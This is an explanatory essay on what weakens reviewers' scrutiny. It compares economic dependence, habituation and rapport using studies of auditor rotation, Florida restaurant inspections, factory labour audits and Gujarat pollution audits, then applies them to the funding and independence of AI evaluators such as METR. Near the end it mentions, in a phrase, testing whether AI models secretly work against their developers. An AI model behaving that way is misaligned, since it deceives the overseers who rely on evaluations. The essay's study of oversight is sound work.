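The distinction also affects which remedies might work. A fine for knowingly approving false accounts gives a dishonest auditor a reason to stop, but may have little effect on one who sincerely thinks the accounts are true. Moore and colleagues suggest that auditors need opposing pressures strong enough to make them criticize their own work before they decide. They prefer quick review by respected colleagues whose views the auditor cannot easily guess. Internal reviewers can help only if the people who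 want to keep the client cannot override them. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had an internal group meant to provide a similar check, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on Enron.

Zhang's results give some reason to think that auditors respond to penalties, since leniency towards important clients disappeared at smaller firms once the law raised the cost of failure. Those auditors may have known they were being lenient, or fear of a lawsuit may have made them look harder at figures they had previously talked themselves into accepting. The experiment by Das and colleagues does not settle the question either, because participants stated the lowest allowance they would accept, not the amount they believed was correct.

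Unconscious bias could also explain why a reviewer's error grows while her stake stays constant. Suppose the wish to keep the machinery maker as a client leads its partner each year to accept a reserve a third of a percentage point lower than she otherwise would, and she judges each figure against the previous year's. After nine years the reserve has fallen from 6% to 3%. To an outsider she would seem to be steadily losing her independence, although neither her stake nor her bias has changed since her second year. A new partner at the same firm would start from the low figure and have the same reason to accept another small cut.

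## What do company audit records show?

Chinese auditors correct their clients' figures more often in the years just before and after a mandatory change of partner than in other years. In the United States, the largest study of such changes found almost no difference. Audit records cover real clients and real fees, which the experiments lacked. But nobody assigned these auditors to their clients at random, so the value of each study depends on which other factors it controls for.

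### American partners over a five-year term

The American audit regulator collects partners' names, hours and risk ratings from the largest audit firms for its inspections. It gave Gipper and colleagues access to these confidential records for 2008 to 2014. Their 2017 working paper covers 3,333 public companies, 2,385 compulsory partner changes after five years and 1,467 that came earlier. The published article, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), reaches the same main conclusions.

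In simplified form, their statistical model is:

quality = client's usual level + year effect + firm tenure effect + b × partner tenure + other controls

The model includes each company's usual level, so it compares the company with itself at different points in its partners' terms. In the table, b is the change, in percentage points, associated with each extra year of partner tenure.

| Measure | Average | Change per extra year | Statistically significant? |
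|---|---|---|---|
| Size of accruals, as a share of assets | 8.9% | 0.0 | No |
| Accounts that later needed restating | 17.2% | −0.2 | No |
| Restatements announced that year | 5.9% | −0.5 | Yes |
| Going-concern opinions | 1.4% | 0.0 | No |
| Faults found by the regulator, in inspected audits | 34.2% | +0.5 | No |
| Faults found by the firm's own inspectors, in inspected audits | 26.1% | +0.3 | No |

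The only clear result is that announced restatements were about two percentage points less common in a partner's fifth year than in her first. New partners, or their clients, seem to find old mistakes. But accounts from late in a partner's term needed restating no more often than accounts from early in it. If partners had grown lax, errors should have been more common in the later years. Perhaps every partner misses some errors and a new partner catches a few of them, in which case changing partners helps even if nobody's attention has faded.

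Gipper and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets for each year of tenure. But a test for a rising trend would not detect a slow drift like the machinery maker's, because the shrinking reserve makes accruals too high by the same small amount every year.

Inspections assess the audit work more directly, but they cover only about a tenth of the audits, and for these the model compares different clients of the same firm, so the estimates are much rougher. The regulator's findings could have risen by about nine points between the first and fifth years, within the usual margin of error. The rate of major faults found by the firms' own inspectors rose by 0.8 points a year from an average of 8.8%, but the researchers treat this cautiously because the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.09).

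Some weak partners may also leave before they can affect the results for years four and five. When a partner left early without an obvious reason such as retirement or promotion, the client was more likely to have restated its accounts in the year before, and the regulator was more likely to have found faults. This suggests that firms remove some partners for poor work.

An audit firm that depends on a client might instead remove a partner for being too strict. Gipper and colleagues mention two examples from before their study period, Arthur Andersen's removal of Carl Bass from the Enron audit and KPMG's removal of Ronald Safran from the Xerox audit. If this were the usual reason for early partner changes, audits should have been better before the change than after it, but the average pattern doesn't show that.

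Another result counts against economic dependence as the cause. Clients can leave more easily in cities where audit firms compete hard, so partners there have more reason to give way to them. The researchers split the sample by local competition and found no difference in how audit quality changed over a partner's term.

### What a new partner inherits

Changing the lead partner may have little effect because lead partners do so little of the work. In the American data, the median lead partner spends 293 hours a year on a client, about 4.5% of the total hours.

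Firms also have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before taking over. Gipper told CFO Dive that firms do this to reduce disruption. For large clients, the shadowing reportedly begins up to two years before the handover.

Partners' hours fit this description. Outgoing lead partners spent about 15% less time on a client in their fifth year than in their third, while the total hours of all partners on the audit rose slightly. The rise was clearest at large clients, where new lead partners then needed no extra hours in their first year. At smaller clients there was no sign of shadowing, and new lead partners worked extra hours.

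Shadowing is a sensible way to avoid a bad first audit, but it can weaken the fresh look a new partner brings. At the machinery maker, the incoming partner would hear why a 3.33% reserve is reasonable before she had formed her own view. By the time she signed an opinion, she might already be using that figure as her benchmark. She would also have met the finance director through a colleague who trusts him.

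If each partner passes a slightly looser standard to the next in this way, the decline grows with the number of years the firm has held the client. The American study could miss that decline, because its model removes any change that goes with the firm's tenure in order to isolate the effect of the individual partner. The absence of a fresh-look benefit is therefore weak evidence against habituation.

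The effect was larger when the lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, changed at the same time. In the first year after such a change, the client was more likely to announce a restatement, and the auditors were more likely to report a serious weakness in its internal controls. The firm still depended on the same fee, so economic dependence does not easily explain this. Habituation, rapport or the newcomers' freedom from past decisions could explain it. However, a firm may replace both partners because something has already gone wrong.

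When companies replaced their whole audit firm, the new firms reported in the first year more weaknesses in the companies' controls, but the regulator also found more faults in the new firms' audits. Gipper and colleagues attribute both results mainly to the new firms' unfamiliarity with their clients.

### Stricter audits around Chinese rotations

Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), had access to China's records of audit adjustments, which the American researchers lacked. According to ACCA's *Quality audit* (2018), they found the following rates.

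| Year of the audit | Share of audits with an adjustment |
|---|---|
| Outgoing partner's final year | 77% |
| New partner's first year | 75% |
| Years unaffected by rotation | 66% |

Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profit as raised it. The reductions averaged 16.2% of reported profit, and the increases averaged 9.8%.

A fresh look could explain the higher rate in the first year. The higher rate in the final year fits dependence, or the prospect of a colleague reading the files, better than it fits habituation and growing rapport. The outgoing partner may be correcting errors she previously let pass, or she may be looking harder and finding new ones, but in both cases she could still catch errors after years of exposure.

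Zhang told ACCA that the result did not surprise the researchers. He pointed to the importance of relationships, or *guanxi*, in China and suggested that a long relationship may encourage collusion. A partner who colludes knows about the problem but fails to report it. This explanation combines rapport with self-interest, and the adjustment rates cannot separate the two. They also cannot rule out the more innocent explanation that managers prefer to clear up old problems with a partner they know before a new one arrives.

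Different measures may explain some of the difference between the two countries. A study of published accounts can miss a change in how often auditors intervene, because adjustments made in private leave those accounts correct. The legal setting probably matters too. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese listed companies between 2004 and 2011. They found that audit quality improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, most of all in provinces where legal institutions were weak and no small group of audit firms dominated the market. They found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger.

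In a province with weak courts and many rival firms, an auditor has little reason to fear lawsuits and can easily lose a client. These conditions should make dependence worse, but they give no obvious reason for attention to fade faster. The regional pattern therefore fits economic dependence better than habituation. Still, firms where courts are stronger may also have better internal checks, which would catch a habituated partner's mistakes as well as a dependent partner's favours to clients.

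Chinese partners could also return to a client after two years away. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012), in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, found that a return was more likely when the client had suffered larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Returning partners tended to treat their former clients favourably. Two years away should have weakened habituation, so this leniency suggests a personal tie or a mutual interest more than habituation. A client that can wait for its old partner has less reason to accept a strict new one.

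Even a partner who never returns may have some influence over her successor. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors raise doubts about how well rotation works in China. A new auditor who owes her predecessor a favour may hesitate to reverse her predecessor's decisions, even if she sees at once that they were wrong.

### When the client follows the partner

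When a client follows its audit partner to another firm, the firm changes but the personal tie and the partner's long exposure to the client continue. In a 2009 Chinese study of forced audit firm changes, Chen, Su and Wu found that clients with more earnings management were more likely to follow their partner. Earnings management means using accounting choices to reach a desired profit. Companies that do this have a reason to keep a lenient partner.

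Yet Chen and colleagues found that aggressive clients who followed and kept their former partner were less likely to report abnormally high earnings management over the next three years. Habituation or rapport alone would predict the opposite, since the partner brought both with her.

Su and Wu found a less reassuring result in *Client following former audit partners and audit quality* (2016), which covers Chinese listed companies from 2001 to 2013. Partners who changed firms were significantly less likely to issue a modified opinion to clients who followed them by choice than the new firm's auditors were in its other audits that year. They were also less likely to issue one to these clients than partners were to clients who had followed after regulators sanctioned the old firm. There were signs that partners had favoured the clients who followed by choice before the move as well.

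Partners in both groups knew their clients well, but sanctions against the old firm had drawn attention to one group. Su and Wu conclude that close bonds harm audits when regulators and the public are not paying attention. If they are right, partners with close bonds can still recognise problems, because they act on them when someone might check. It is therefore more likely that they fail to report problems, or don't make the effort to find them, than that they have lost the ability to notice them.

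However, a client that changes firms just to keep its partner probably values that partner more than a client that has to leave anyway. The voluntary followers may therefore have had closer ties, or more to hide, from the start. It is also hard to generalise about which clients follow. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) found that, after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, American companies with greater conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders were more likely to stop using their former auditors. Companies with higher switching costs were more likely to follow their old team. In China, by contrast, the aggressive companies were the ones that followed.

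### Personal ties and fees in the same model

Ye, Carson and Simnett, in *Threats to auditor independence* (2011), measured several ties between auditors and Australian companies in 2002, before new rules restricted those ties. They recorded how long the audit firm and audit partner had served, whether the company had a director with a long relationship with the auditor, whether people at the company had formerly worked for the audit firm, and how much the company paid for services other than auditing.

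Long partner tenure was associated with fewer going-concern opinions. Fees for other services, combined with alumni ties, also reduced these opinions, which suggests that money and personal connections may reinforce each other. Longer firm tenure and alumni ties were both associated with clients buying more of these other services.

Since the researchers considered fees for other services alongside partner tenure, those fees are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the partner result. It could reflect habituation, rapport, or a partner's personal stake in the audit fee, which fees for other services do not measure. An earlier Australian study by Carey and Simnett (2006) also found fewer going-concern opinions under long-serving partners, but only outside the Big Four. Attention should fade at large firms too, though their internal checks may make up for it.

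Spain had almost the opposite pattern. In *Audit partner tenure and independence in a low litigation risk setting*, Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch studied listed companies from 2002 to 2010 and found no significant link between partner tenure and the chance of a qualified opinion, even where the audit firm had served for an extremely long time. Longer firm tenure was associated with fewer qualified opinions before the financial crisis, but not during the downturn or over the period as a whole.

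Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch point out that people, not firms, form personal relationships. If rapport were the main problem, partner tenure should therefore matter more than firm tenure. The Spanish result from before the crisis fits a firm's wish to keep its clients, or routines that outlast individual partners, better than friendship. The researchers suggest that auditors became stricter in the downturn because the risk of lawsuits rose. Habituation could also explain the change, since a company's figures change suddenly in a crisis, and even an auditor whose benchmark shifts should notice sudden changes.

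Testing tenure and fee dependence together could help separate these explanations. If economic dependence is the cause, long service should weaken audits more where a client supplies a large share of the auditor's income, whereas habituation should have much the same effect whatever the share. But researchers disagree even about the basic effect of firm tenure. According to Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, Lim and Tan (2010) found that auditors with longer tenure were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to distressed companies, while Gul and colleagues (2011) found that they were less likely to.

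### One audit firm's ratings of its own work

Bell, Causholli and Knechel studied internal quality ratings, which avoid some of the problems with published accounts. Their results differed between public and privately held companies, according to the University of Kentucky's summary.

In audits of public companies, quality rose slowly throughout the auditor's relationship with the company, but it was not statistically significantly higher than in the first year until after 13 years. In audits of private companies, quality improved quickly after the first year but fell back in very long relationships, until it was indistinguishable from that of a first-year audit. Larger fees for non-audit services were associated with better audits of public companies and worse audits of private ones.

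Bell, Causholli and Knechel attribute the difference between public and private audits to markets and regulators, which they say kept the auditors of public companies disciplined even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. Such outside pressure should act mainly on an auditor's incentives, so the difference fits economic dependence. But private companies may also have a single owner who deals with the auditor for decades, which gives them more chance to build rapport. The ratings cannot show whether economic dependence or rapport weakened the private audits.

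The sample is also small for such detailed conclusions. Gipper and colleagues report major faults in 7.5% of audits, which would be about 20 of the 265. Splitting these between public and private clients, and again by tenure, would leave only a handful of bad audits in any group. A few unusual clients could therefore account for much of the decline seen in very long relationships.

### Long relationships differ from the start

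The larger difficulty is that studies like this one compare different clients. A company that has kept its auditor for 20 years may already have differed from other companies when it hired that auditor.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 80 companies each hire a new auditor. Forty of these pairs get on easily, and the auditor makes a large correction in 10% of years. The other 40 often quarrel, and the auditor makes a large correction in 30% of years. Each year, half of the remaining quarrelling pairs split up, while the easy pairs stay together.

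| Year of the relationship | Easy pairs left | Difficult pairs left | Average rate of large corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 17% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 12% |

Corrections seem to fall steadily with tenure, although no auditor has become more lenient. If the same percentages measured restatements, auditors would seem to improve with experience. Selection can therefore produce evidence for either side of the debate, depending on the measure.

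Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found in real data that pairs of companies and auditors that would stay together for a long time differed from the outset from pairs that would soon separate, in ways that also affect the usual measures of audit quality. Tenure could not have caused these differences, because they existed when the relationships began.

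The researchers then compared each pair of client and audit firm only with itself over time. They found no evidence that audit quality changed as the relationship grew longer, and concluded that selection probably explains the links earlier studies reported.

Gipper and colleagues' data show something similar for partners. With basic controls, abnormal accruals fell by about 0.1% of assets for each year of partner tenure, which would suggest that audits improve. The effect shrank by nearly half and lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for more differences between companies and for how long the audit firm had served. It shrank a little further when they compared each client with itself over time.

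Following a pair over time makes it hard to separate the effect of tenure from general changes in auditing, because tenure and the calendar year advance together. If audits were getting stricter everywhere during those years, the general improvement could hide a real decline within each pair. Researchers have to assume something about how audits were changing overall before they can isolate the effect of firm tenure. Partner tenure is easier to separate from calendar time because it restarts at one after every rotation.

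### Which findings survive

Zhou and colleagues studied firm tenure, so their result does not directly overturn findings about partners or about clients who follow them. But the same objection applies to those findings to different degrees.

| Finding | What the researchers compared | How far selection could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No general decline over an American partner's term | Mostly the same client in different years | A little, because some weak partners leave early |
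| More adjustments around Chinese partner rotations | Years near a compulsory change and other years | Less than in most studies, because a rule sets the date |
| Fewer modified opinions for Chinese clients who follow by choice | Voluntary followers and other clients | Substantially, because the clients choose to follow |
| Fewer going-concern opinions under long-serving Australian partners | Different companies | Substantially |
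| Fewer qualified opinions with long firm tenure in Spain before the crisis | Mostly different companies | Substantially |
| Worse audits of private clients in very long relationships | Different audits by one firm | Substantially |

The Chinese adjustments are therefore the best evidence from company audits that scrutiny weakens during a partner's term. Partners became stricter before anyone replaced them, which suggests that their incentives and expectation of being checked mattered more than habituation. The American results suggest that scrutiny need not weaken over five years, at least where regulators inspect audits and investors can sue.

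Both findings provide little evidence about partners who stay for 15 or 20 years, because rotation rules now prevent such long terms at most listed companies. Longer terms are still possible at American not-for-profit organisations, where no law requires partner rotation, although audit firms generally change partners after seven years. Gipper and colleagues report that Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2015) examined auditors' reports on these organisations' internal controls and found results consistent with partners becoming too close to their clients. Selection could also affect this result, since an organisation with few problems may have little reason to ask for a different partner.

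## What happens when the inspected party does not pay the inspector?

Florida's restaurant inspectors earn a fixed state salary, so a restaurant owner has no fee to withhold from them. Yet *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. The study analysed state records of 426,831 inspections by 358 inspectors at 60,976 restaurants from 2003 to 2010.

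Company audit records cannot offer this comparison. If scrutiny also weakens where there is no fee, economic dependence cannot be the only cause.

### How the Florida inspections work

The state's Division of Hotels and Restaurants inspects each restaurant without warning, on average a little less than twice a year. Each inspector works through a list of 55 items, from food temperature to the state of the floors, and reports about eight violations on a typical visit. The state sorts the items into critical violations, risk factors and non-critical violations. In just over a quarter of inspections, the inspector has not inspected the restaurant before.

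Restaurant owners have little reason to buy an inspector's goodwill. Only 1.6% of regular inspections lead to a fine, which averages $861. A separate branch of the agency sets the amount, and the restaurant can appeal. Jin and Lee use these facts to argue against regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they oversee. They add that an owner who wanted to bribe an inspector would have reason to do so on her first visit rather than wait for a later one.

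This argument works better against bribery than against rapport. An inspector who likes the owner may overlook a fault without expecting anything in return, and she can only grow to like him after they have met.

### Did dirtier restaurants get the new inspectors?

Jin and Lee found no sign that the agency sent new inspectors to restaurants with bad records, which could have explained the 27% gap. Ten extra violations at one inspection made a new inspector about 1.4 percentage points less likely at the next. Critical violations on their own made a new inspector more likely, but that effect was also tiny.

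Restaurants mostly get new inspectors because of staff turnover. The agency gives inspectors territories near their homes, so when an inspector leaves or starts, restaurants in that area get a new one regardless of the state of their kitchens. Jin and Lee ran a second analysis that used only the inspector changes predicted by turnover. Newcomers still reported more violations in all three categories, so selective assignment is unlikely to have created the gap. The size of the gap does depend on the method, since the estimate for non-critical violations was almost three times as large as in the main analysis.

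### Attention or tailoring?

Restaurants can also adapt to a particular inspector. Suppose she is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature. An owner who expects her back will clean the bathrooms and worry less about the fridge. She finds few violations on her next visit, while a newcomer who cares about temperature finds many. Reported violations would fall and rise as they do in Florida, even if every inspector were equally attentive on every visit.

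Inspectors do differ a great deal in strictness, so Jin and Lee had to separate this tailoring from changes in attention. In simplified form, their model for each category of violation is:

log(expected violations) = s + a × N + g × (s − p) + other controls

Here s is the current inspector's usual strictness across all the restaurants she visits, and p is her predecessor's. N is 1 if she is new to the restaurant and 0 otherwise. The term with g measures the effect of a restaurant having prepared for the wrong inspector, and a measures how much more a new inspector reports, regardless of who came before her.

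Tailoring to overall strictness mattered little. A newcomer who is 65% stricter than her predecessor reports only 1.9% more critical violations than she would if the restaurant had expected her. The effect was about zero for risk factors and slightly negative for non-critical violations. The newcomer effect was much larger. A newcomer reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than an inspector on her second visit.

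A restaurant could still tailor its efforts within a category by fixing the particular faults its inspector tends to cite. Jin and Lee checked for this by rerunning the model on four of the most frequently cited items.

| Item | Category | Extra violations reported by a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Food labels and date marks | Risk factor | 16.7% |
| Protection of food from contamination | Risk factor | 10.8% |
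| Clean surfaces that touch food | Non-critical | 3.8% |
| Clean surfaces that do not touch food | Non-critical | 9.0% |

They conclude that tailoring to specific items explains only a small part of the newcomer effect. That seems right for the two risk factors, whose average is almost as high as their category's. But it seems to understate tailoring for the two cleaning items, whose average of 6.4% is only half their category's. Restaurants may well have learned which surfaces their regular inspector looks at.

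The same four items allow a rough test of whether rapport explains the gap. Rapport should matter most in debatable cases, and whether a surface is clean enough is more debatable than whether a container has a date on it. Yet the gap is largest for labels and date marks. Four items are too few to settle the question, but the pattern fits inspectors who stop checking every container better than inspectors who give friendly owners the benefit of the doubt.

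Jin and Lee attribute between 48% and 67% of the raw gap to declining attention, which they never observe directly. The state records contain only what inspectors reported, so a violation an inspector missed looks the same as one she saw and let pass. "Attention" is their name for the part of the gap that remains after they control for tailoring, assignment and the other factors.

### The fall comes at the second visit

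Most of the change in Florida happens by an inspector's second visit, whereas habituation should build up with exposure. Jin and Lee's estimates imply that an inspector typically reports 0.29 fewer critical violations on her second visit than on her first, a drop equal to 18% of the average. Between the second and third visits, the number falls by only another 0.013, or less than 1%. Reported risk factors fall by about 14% of their average at first, then by nearly 2% with each later visit.

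An inspector's second visit to a kitchen comes about six months after her first, and she has probably inspected around a hundred other places in between. She has had little chance to get used to that kitchen's particular faults, so a quick drop after one visit fits a change in how hard she looks better than a gradual shift in what seems normal to her.

A steady count could still hide slow habituation. If an inspector overlooked a little more each time while the kitchen got a little worse, she might keep reporting the same number of violations. A new inspector would then find more violations after a long spell under one inspector than after a short one. The raw averages for critical violations show this pattern.

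| Visits made so far by the previous inspector | Violations reported if she returns | Violations reported if a newcomer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 4 to 6 | 1.43 | 2.13 |
| 7 to 9 | 1.48 | 2.25 |
| 10 or more | 1.49 | 2.20 |

But long spells necessarily fall later in the records, and Jin and Lee found that newcomers' counts were rising over time anyway. Once they controlled for the date, the restaurant and the inspector, the pattern almost disappeared. They estimated that a newcomer who follows eight visits by the same inspector reports only about 0.02 more critical violations than one who follows a single visit. This is evidence against the idea that overlooked faults build up slowly.

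Another of their analyses is less clear. When they compared inspections that were equally likely to be done by a new inspector, the gap in critical violations grew from 0.22 after one visit by the previous inspector to 0.64 after five. This method did not match inspections on how strict each inspector usually was, so the regression is probably the better guide, but the result leaves some room for a gradual decline in scrutiny.

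The records also provide little evidence about very long service. The previous inspector had made fewer than four visits on average, or about two years' worth. An auditor in her fifteenth year with a client may have had time to get used to faults that a Florida inspector would still notice.

### Are returning inspectors just saving effort?

Jin and Lee suggest that the drop may occur because inspectors save effort. On her first visit, an inspector doesn't know where the problems are, so she looks everywhere. When she returns, she concentrates on the areas where she found faults before. The restaurant expects this and puts its own effort into the same areas, so she finds even less.

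A simple rule shows why the drop would come so quickly. An inspector who economises on effort checks an item when:

chance of a violation × value of finding it > cost of checking

In an invented example, each item has a 10% chance of a violation overall. The chance is 5% if the item was clean at the last inspection and 55% if it had a violation. Checking an item takes one minute, and the inspector thinks finding a violation is worth 15 minutes of her time. On the first visit, each check is worth 1.5 minutes to her, so she checks everything. On the second visit, checking an item that was clean last time is worth only 0.75 minutes, so she skips all such items and her effort drops at once rather than gradually.

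But an inspector who reasoned this way would eventually check those items again. By the third visit, her information about them is a year old and the chance of a violation has risen to 7.5%, which makes a check worth slightly more than a minute. A habituated inspector would have no such reason to go back. In Florida, the counts don't recover on later visits, which is weak evidence against saving effort as the only explanation. But the average would also be flat if inspectors skipped different areas on different visits.

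Other results confirm that inspectors' effort varies even without a fee. An inspector reported nearly 4% fewer violations for each inspection she had already completed that day, probably because she was tired. Inspectors with 30 or fewer inspections on record reported between 18% and 27% more violations than others. Jin and Lee controlled for both, so neither explains the gap between first and second visits.

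Jin and Lee also mention less sensible causes: a tendency to see what one expects and a reluctance to contradict oneself. An inspector who cites a crack in the wall on her third visit may be admitting that she missed it twice. This reluctance could also begin at the second visit, so the timing cannot rule it out. A record of when each fault first appeared would help test for it, since an inspector protecting her earlier reports should be willing to cite new faults but not old ones. Jin and Lee take no position on whether the loss of attention is rational or a bias.

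### What happened when inspectors got reminders

If inspectors overlook things they could have found, reminding them what to look for should help. Florida came close to testing this when it gave its inspectors handheld computers in early 2004. The old paper form listed 55 broad categories on two pages, while the computers reminded inspectors of about 1,000 specific violations and explained each one.

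Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, used the first visit with the device to separate detection from the restaurants' own behaviour. Owners did not know the inspector would bring it, so they had no reason to clean more than usual. The 11.3% rise in reported violations on that visit should therefore reflect better detection. Reported violations then fell by about 5.4% with each further visit with the device, because restaurants cleaned up or because inspectors expected cleaner kitchens and looked less carefully. At least part of that fall was probably real improvement, since outbreaks of foodborne illness linked to restaurants became less common where inspectors used the device.

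The study compared each inspector's reports on the same restaurant before and after she began using the device. Her salary, past exposure to the kitchen and relationship with the owner were much the same, yet she reported more violations afterward. This suggests that many violations had gone unreported because nothing prompted her to look for them. That isn't certain, because the device also made reports easier to file, and Jin and Lee treat hiding a violation as equivalent to not looking for it.

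Reminders did not remove newcomers' advantage, though. In the repetition study, inspectors used the device in 89% of inspections, yet newcomers still reported 13–18% more violations. With a longer list, an inspector may know what to look for but still check less carefully than she would in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Jin and Lee also simulated what would happen if the agency assigned inspectors at random within each district, so that inspectors new to the restaurant carried out more than 80% of inspections. Reported non-critical violations rose by 11% and critical ones by 18%. The simulation assumes that inspectors would remain as thorough on first visits when nearly every visit was a first visit. When the simulation made every inspector as strict as the strictest one, reported violations rose 12 to 17 times as much as they did under random assignment. A new inspector may therefore find fewer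 violations than a strict predecessor would have.

### Factory audits with two kinds of payer

Florida shows what happens without a fee, but not how much a fee would add. Measuring that requires reviewers who do the same job for different payers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studies such reviewers at one of the world's largest social auditing companies. They check whether factories follow the labour standards of the brands they supply, looking for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does.

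The researchers studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Their model included each factory's usual level of violations, so it compared a factory mainly with itself. It also accounted for how many times the company had already audited the factory, since factories tend to fix problems from one audit to the next.

| Feature of the audit | Coefficient | Standard error | Approximate effect |
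|---|---|---|---|
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | −0.043 | 0.020 | 4% fewer violations |
| The factory or its agent paid | −0.084 | 0.026 | 8% fewer violations |

The model included both who paid and whether the auditor was returning, so the effect of a returning auditor does not simply reflect who paid. Repetition and payment each seem to weaken scrutiny. The estimate for payment is twice as large, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence. They differ by 0.041, with a standard error of about 0.033 if they are independent.

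The payment result is also the more robust of the two, remaining statistically significant in every subsample that Short and colleagues tried. The coefficient for returning auditors shrank by about a third, to −0.028 in audits by two or more people and to −0.027 when they left out each factory's first audit, and neither figure was statistically significant. Perhaps a colleague who has never seen the factory catches some of what the returning auditor misses. But the smaller samples also made the estimates less precise, so the effect may not have changed at all.

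This could also help explain why the effect of returning was so much smaller than in Florida, where inspectors visit alone, so a newcomer completely replaces the previous inspector. The Florida figure may also be larger because it still includes some tailoring by restaurants.

The payer was not assigned at random, since the brands nearly always decided whether they or their suppliers would pay. Interviews suggested that brands did not base this decision on a factory's record or its managers' attitude, and comparing each factory with itself controls for characteristics that don't change. But a brand that pays for an audit may care more about the result and ask for a tougher one. The model controlled for the country of the brand's headquarters but not for the individual brand, so some of the 8% could reflect more demanding brands rather than auditors going easy on factories that paid.

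The company did not assign returning auditors at random either, but it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which have no obvious link to a factory's violations. Even if both estimates are right, they don't show why a returning auditor is more lenient. Short and colleagues suggest that she may focus on the problems she found last time, or may have developed a cosy rapport with the managers. The first explanation resembles the behaviour of the returning inspectors in Florida.

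### Experience with the job and experience with the site

An auditor's years in the profession need not have the same effect as years spent auditing the same factory. In the factory audits, teams with a longer-serving member found more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Short and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on government reviewers, including patent examiners and inspectors of American drug plants, which found that more experienced reviewers were less strict.

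One explanation is that experienced inspectors use more judgement. Short and colleagues cite Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who argued that new inspectors apply the rules strictly because they lack the confidence to decide which violations are dangerous. An experienced inspector may choose not to cite a trivial fault, which lowers her reporting rate but may leave the public no worse off.

The Florida results count against using the same argument to excuse returning inspectors, who know each kitchen well enough to ignore what doesn't matter there. If they were leaving out only trivial faults, the gap should be smallest for critical violations, but it was largest for those.

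### When the paying client loses control of the auditor

Under the existing system of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, the audited party chose and paid the auditor. Duflo and colleagues found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below that limit. Inattentive auditors would make errors of all sizes, so this clustering suggests that the auditors were aiming for a figure that would pass.

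The trial replaced this system at about half the plants. It assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool. It also set a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, while other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones.

Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

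The trial tested these changes only as a package, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without the repeated readings, a plant could have bribed an auditor no matter how much the fund paid her. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have won work by being known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues also report evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

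The package's results are still good evidence that incentives were the problem. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the researchers found that the same firm reported more truthfully on plants in the trial than on plants outside it. Neither the firm's skill nor any general dulling of its attention could have differed much between the two groups. Rapport is harder to rule out, because random assignment gave the firm unfamiliar plants, while its other clients had chosen it.

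Money weakened detection as well as reporting in Gujarat. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most plants paid. They concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements and wrote down figures anyway.

None of this required long service. The old system's rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Each new firm still depended on the plant for its fee, so it had the same reason as its predecessor to report a figure just under the limit.

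## Which of these causes bear on those who evaluate AI systems?

METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models, takes no payment from the companies that make them. In that respect it is better protected than Gujarat's pollution auditors were under the old system. But METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and a developer that dislikes the results can refuse access next time.

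METR is one of a small number of AI evaluators, people or organisations outside the development team that test an AI system or check a developer's safety claims about it. Some of their work resembles an inspection, in which the evaluator gives a model tasks and records what it does. Other work is closer to a company audit, in which the developer writes a report arguing that its models pose low risk, and the evaluator reviews the argument and the evidence behind it.

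### Who pays the evaluators?

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals. The British government's AI Security Institute is also among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

METR has made its rules on donations stricter. Beth Barnes of METR once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a leading AI developer.

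METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text companies use to meter the use of their models, so METR is getting a product for free. Barnes noted that several companies also gave it free access for research when it was not evaluating anything for them, and listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. If a company stopped the free tokens, METR could use its donations to buy access to the models on sale, but not to those still in development.

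Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

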